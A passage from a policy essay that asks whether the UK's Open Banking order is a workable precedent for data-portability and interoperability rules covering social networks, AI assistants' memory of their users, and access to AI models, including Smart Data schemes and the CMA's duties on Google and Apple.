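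Powerful companies can also take over a standard or ignore it. Brown warns that they may "hijack" standards for their own benefit, and Pavel points to Do Not Track, a browser signal that let users ask websites not to track them across the internet. Work on that standard stopped because too few companies implemented it. The CMA avoided this in banking by ordering the nine banks to adopt the common standard. Pavel also worries that if users could replace a platform's feed or moderation system, the platform might become indispensable infrastructure and gain power.

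More choice may also do little for people least able to use it. Pavel cites the UK energy market, where customers with the fewest resources are often the least likely to switch supplier and so pay more, a problem known as the poverty premium. Pavel asks what else would help people who stay with the default service. Price rules, such as the FCA's on overdrafts, are one possible answer.

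## Does the precedent carry over to digital platforms and AI?

The CMA's order relied on features of banking that other markets only partly share. Five of them made the job much easier:

- Banks hold simple data in much the same form. Bowman (2021) points out in *Why Data Interoperability Is Harder Than It Looks* that even banks with their own internal codes need to translate only a few items, such as the amount, the date and the payee.
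- A customer's records are useful without other customers' data.
- The CMA could identify nine large firms and make them pay.
- The FCA already licensed the firms that would receive the data.
- The CMA had the power to impose a common standard.

The table below shows whether these conditions hold for a social network, an AI assistant's stored memory of its user, and competitors' access to an AI model. The judgements are the author's own.

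| Condition | Banking | Social network | Assistant's memory | Access to an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, uniform data | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Useful without other users' data | Mostly | No | Mostly | Yes |
| A few large firms that could pay | Yes | Yes | Probably | For the strongest models |
| Licensed third parties | Yes | Not yet | Not yet | No |
| Regulator able to impose a standard | Yes | Probably | Possibly | Doubtful |

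The biggest difference between a social network and a bank is how much one person's data depends on other people. If a customer pays a friend £20, a budgeting app can use that record without the friend's agreement. But a user's posts often make little sense without other people's replies and photos, and those people may not want another company to have them. The user also gains little by moving to a new network that cannot reach the old one, so the horizontal link between networks matters more than the data. According to *Our regular regulatory roundup* (2026), a newsletter from the Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes data portability, Utah and South Dakota have nonetheless passed laws requiring social media platforms to support direct transfers of all user data, including each user's list of connections. Utah's law took effect in July 2026, and South Dakota's follows a year later.

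An assistant's memory is closer to a bank record. It usually consists of past conversations and notes about the user's job, allergies or preferred email style, for example, and the assistant consults these notes when it answers. Most of this concerns one person, although people also tell assistants about their families and colleagues. Companies store memories in different ways, but that matters less than it would in banking, because a language model can read another assistant's notes as ordinary text. A single copy may be enough for someone changing assistants, but someone using two side by side would need a continuous connection.

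Access to an AI model is a different kind of remedy from Open Banking, which lets customers move their own data. A competitor that sends requests to a model is using something the owner built. Each answer also uses expensive hardware, whereas a bank can look up a balance for almost nothing. If AI companies had to provide access for free, as banks do, they would be paying part of their competitors' running costs.

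### Is banking a special case?

Bowman, who worked on a 2019 industry review of Open Banking, draws three lessons from Open Banking, one of which is that a regulator has to stay involved for years. Apps are useless if the banks' APIs keep failing, so the Implementation Entity set a target of 0.5 percent downtime a month. It then had to define downtime, and chose five requests in a row without a reply within 30 seconds in total. Between June 2018 and early 2021, the target was met only twice.

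Bowman also warns that interoperability may not produce the results policymakers want. Bowman argues that if easy sharing of transaction history did not make people switch banks, sharing a list of contacts may not make them switch social networks.

Open Banking also suited conditions particular to banking. Many customers buy credit cards, loans and savings accounts from the bank that holds their current account, even when other firms offer better deals, so rivals can compete for these extra products. Banks record transactions anyway, whereas supermarkets pay for data through loyalty card discounts. If customers could pass that data to a rival, a supermarket would have less reason to offer the discounts. Bowman thinks firms could likewise have less reason to offer free digital services that earn money from user data.

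Each of these points has a reasonable answer. Land and Roberts found the technical side of the standards relatively straightforward, and other countries have since adopted the same underlying technology, so a later regulator would not have to start from nothing. Bowman was writing before sweeping became widely used. An AI company has an incentive to remember what users tell it even if it must share the information, because doing so improves its own assistant's answers. The loyalty card problem applies more strongly to conclusions the company has paid to draw about its users than to what users tell it.

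### Could a mandate entrench the largest firms?

Rigby and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open Banking* that interoperability rules will mostly benefit dominant firms unless governments first reduce concentration. Large banks can influence the standards, or comply in a way so cumbersome that customers give up. They can also copy successful fintech products or buy the firms that make them. JPMorgan Chase bought or invested in more than 40 fintech firms between 2021 and early 2023. Rigby and Sharma add that large technology companies may gain more than start-ups, since they already have many customers and are good at analysing data.

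Most of their evidence comes from the United States, where the rule they discuss was still a proposal. Banks there could choose which intermediaries to work with, and people from the largest banks held most leadership positions in the main standards group. This shows how incumbents can shape a voluntary system, but it is weak evidence about what happens under a mandate.

The UK's experience gives limited support to their argument. The nine banks missed deadlines and built consent screens that discouraged users, but an independent trustee could overrule them, and the order did not noticeably improve their market position. Land and Roberts think a purely voluntary approach would probably have failed, because the banks "had both the ability and the incentive to frustrate it". Land and Roberts ran the reform at the CMA, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their reasoning is sound, because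 a firm has little reason to build a system that it expects will make it lose customers.

Breaking up large firms first could also take many years, and customers would have no access to rival services in the meantime. Rigby and Sharma are right that interoperability is a poor substitute for other competition policy, but that doesn't mean it has to wait until those other policies are in place.

### Do data aggregators become the new gatekeepers?

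If banks lose power, it may pass to data aggregators, the companies that carry data between many banks and many apps. Awrey and Macey (2022) study these companies in *The Promise and Perils of Open Finance*. In the United States, one aggregator, Plaid, already linked more than 9,000 deposit-taking institutions with over 4,000 fintech firms.

The arithmetic shows why aggregators are attractive. If each of 4,000 apps built its own connection to each of 9,000 institutions, they would need

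4,000 × 9,000 = 36 million connections.

If all firms connect through one aggregator, each needs only one connection, or 13,000 in all. Adding banks also makes the aggregator more useful to apps, and vice versa. Developers prefer to write software for the largest aggregator. Awrey and Macey expect the market to move towards monopoly as a result, and warn that the monopolist could charge high prices, refuse access or start competing with its own clients.

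This prediction is about the United States, which has thousands of banks and had no common standard. In the UK, an app can connect to all nine large banks through the same standard, so it has less need of an aggregator. Some UK apps still depend on intermediaries for authorisation as well as technology, so a common standard reduces this source of power but does not remove it.

Awrey and Macey propose licensing aggregators, having the government promote standard APIs, and barring aggregators from unreasonably refusing access or offering financial products. The ban on offering financial products would be hard to apply to an AI assistant that gathers data from many services, because people use the assistant for the advice it gives based on that data.

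### What happened when the UK extended the model

The UK government calls its wider version of Open Banking "Smart Data". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows regulations that require businesses to give a customer's data to an authorised third party when the customer asks, and to publish or provide data about themselves and their products (SCL, *UK government consults on Smart Data opportunities*, 2025).

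The UK government's *Smart Data Strategy* (March 2026) set a target of at least five active schemes by 2030 and at least 20 by 2035, in sectors that include energy, property, transport and digital markets. In January 2026, eight years after it began, Open Banking was still the only scheme in operation. Duncan (2026) reported in *UK's Department for Business and Trade seeks input on Smart Data scheme* that in July the government was still asking for evidence on how schemes might work in property, retail, transport, trade and agrifood. Australia has moved faster. It started with banking, added energy, and planned to include non-bank lenders from July 2026.

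One difficulty is deciding who should run each scheme. *The future of Smart Data* (Myers, Suresan and colleagues, 2026), a consultants' report for the Department for Business and Trade, advises against copying Open Banking's arrangement, in which the largest firms set up and fund the standards body. Many sectors have no clear group of large firms that could do this. The report also says that large data holders should not have sole control of such a body, because some may want to limit data sharing, and that the banks' costs were out of proportion to what they gained. It recommends that government departments hold a competition to choose a body for each sector, with a central office to coordinate and existing regulators to enforce the rules.

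Consumer AI assistants probably do have a clear group of large firms. A few companies run the most widely used ones, and a regulator could name them as the CMA named the nine banks. But AI as a whole also includes chip makers, cloud providers, developers who release their models for anyone to download, and thousands of apps built on other companies' models. An assistant is also harder to define than a current account, because it may be part of a search engine, a phone or an office program. A narrow rule for large assistants could therefore use something like the banking model, although the consultants' worries about cost and control would still apply.

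The UK government has also consulted on digital markets directly, receiving 54 responses. *Smart Data opportunities in digital markets* (2026) reports broad agreement that a Smart Data scheme would be useful but much less agreement on its design. Respondents said that data in digital markets is more varied than in finance and more closely tied to what makes each product different. They were also unsure who would be legally responsible for data that involves several people or that a company has inferred. Some thought a scheme could support AI services that use a person's own data as context, so AI companies could receive data under it as well as have to share it. In May 2026 the government promised to consult on a design "shortly".

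### Current duties on Google and Apple

The CMA can also impose rules called conduct requirements under a separate digital competition law. It can do this when it finds that a company has "strategic market status", meaning a powerful and lasting position in a digital activity.

On 17 June 2026 the CMA used this power to make Google give authorised third parties free tools for transferring UK users' search data. Google had built such a tool to comply with EU law and already offered it voluntarily in the UK, so the main change is that Google can no longer withdraw it at will. The CMA's *Data Portability Conduct Requirement* (2026) excludes data that Google infers about its users. The CMA also declined to require access in near real time, which some businesses and campaigners had wanted. One business complained about a yellow warning sign on Google's consent screen, a milder version of a problem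 Open Banking had in its early years. The CMA did not change its approach to those screens.

Two respondents told the CMA that portability alone would not affect Google's market status in search. The CMA's stated aim was only to let people take their data to other businesses, which could use it to develop new services. Open Banking has achieved something close to this.

Apple's duties come from commitments rather than a conduct requirement. In April 2026 the CMA published Apple's final commitments, which include a process for developers to request access to features of its mobile operating system. The CMA's *Apple’s mobile platform* also lists consultations on two possible requirements, one on "steering", in which app developers direct customers to offers outside the App Store, and one on access to the iPhone's contactless chip. The CMA had announced no final decision on either by 2 December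 2026. Google made commitments for its mobile platform at the same time as Apple, but those cover app review, app rankings and the use of data.

### Proposals for AI assistants

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) propose that people should be able to move an AI assistant's memory of them to a competitor. They worry that as models become more alike, companies will rely more on what they know about their users to keep them from switching. If the memory can't be moved, someone who has spent a year explaining their work and health to one assistant would have to start again with another.

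The UK's treatment of Google's search data points to a likely dispute over any rule letting users move their data between AI assistants. Users could probably take their conversations, but the company might refuse to hand over the conclusions it had drawn from them. Withholding such conclusions may do less harm than it does in search, since a new assistant could draw its own from the old conversations, though it would need the full text rather than a short summary.

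Some lawmakers have started to consider the idea. In June 2026 DTI reported that bills in California and Virginia would cover AI conversation histories. The European Commission was also monitoring whether to treat some AI services as "virtual assistants", which would bring them under the Digital Markets Act.

Governments could also encourage open standards without imposing them, as a 2026 paper from CEIMIA, a centre of expertise on AI in Montreal, proposes. This would be quicker and would avoid fixing a standard in law while the technology is still changing. Bowman similarly warns that compulsory standards can lock a market into a poor design, especially if incumbents helped to write them. But encouragement is weakest with the company that has the most users, because it has the least reason to make leaving easy. Smaller companies would gladly import memories from it but cannot make it export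 them.

Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that a mandate may be unnecessary. An AI agent can translate between data formats and use websites designed for people, so it could connect two services even if neither provides an API. They expect this to make interoperability cheap and hard for platforms to prevent, but acknowledge that it creates security risks.

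An AI agent that logs in as its user works much like the screen-scraping already tried in banking and carries the same risks. A platform can try to block agents or forbid them in its terms of service. Agents may make a mandate less costly, because companies would not have to agree on every detail of a data format. Rules would still be needed on whether a platform must let agents in, what they may see, and who pays when something goes wrong. The company behind a popular agent could also become a new kind of aggregator.

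### What portability cannot move

A person's memory file can give a competing assistant more information about them, but it cannot make the underlying model more capable. A model's capability depends on its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and on the computing power used to train and run it. Users have no personal share of the weights to transfer to a competitor.

Even a competitor that received the weights would need hardware to run them. Take an invented model with 500 billion weights, each stored in two bytes:

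500 billion × 2 bytes = 1,000 gigabytes.

With chips that hold 80 gigabytes each, the competitor would need at least 13 chips just to load one copy, and many more to serve millions of people. Memory portability could therefore help users move between companies that already have good models, but it would do little for a company that cannot afford to build or rent one. Solving that problem would require other policies, such as public computing facilities or rules on cloud services.

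### Bank data in AI assistants

Data is also moving from banks to AI companies. OpenAI now lets people link their bank accounts to ChatGPT. An assistant with this access could explain a customer's spending or spot a forgotten subscription, much as a budgeting app does. It could also combine the transactions with what the customer has told it about their job, health or plans.

In the UK, a company offering such a service could use the free access that the nine banks must provide, either with its own FCA permission or through an authorised firm. The rules do not reserve that access for small firms, so an AI company with hundreds of millions of users could benefit more than a start-up, as Rigby and Sharma predicted for large technology companies in general. Customers might then find it harder to leave the assistant than the bank. This is a risk rather than an observed result, and customers could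 still gain if the assistant helped them find cheaper loans or better savings accounts.

The imbalance arises because Open Banking requires banks, but not the firms that receive their data, to share data. A customer can tell a bank to send transactions to an AI company, but has no matching right under Open Banking to have the company send its assistant's memory to a bank or a budgeting app. A reciprocal duty would require firms that receive data to share comparable data of their own when the customer asks. In his 2017 review of Open Banking for the Australian government, Scott Farrell recommended a version in which recipients would have to share the data they had received and any equivalent transaction data they held.

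Applying reciprocity to AI would mean deciding which data count as equivalent. Conversations can be far more sensitive than a list of payments, and a bank that received a customer's conversations might use them to judge their credit risk. Customers who refused to share could then face the same suspicion as those who withhold their transaction data. A reciprocal duty on every recipient would also burden the small firms that Open Banking was meant to help. Limiting the duty to the largest recipients would avoid this. Letting customers send the data to any authorised firm, not just their bank, would keep the duty from handing power back to the banks.
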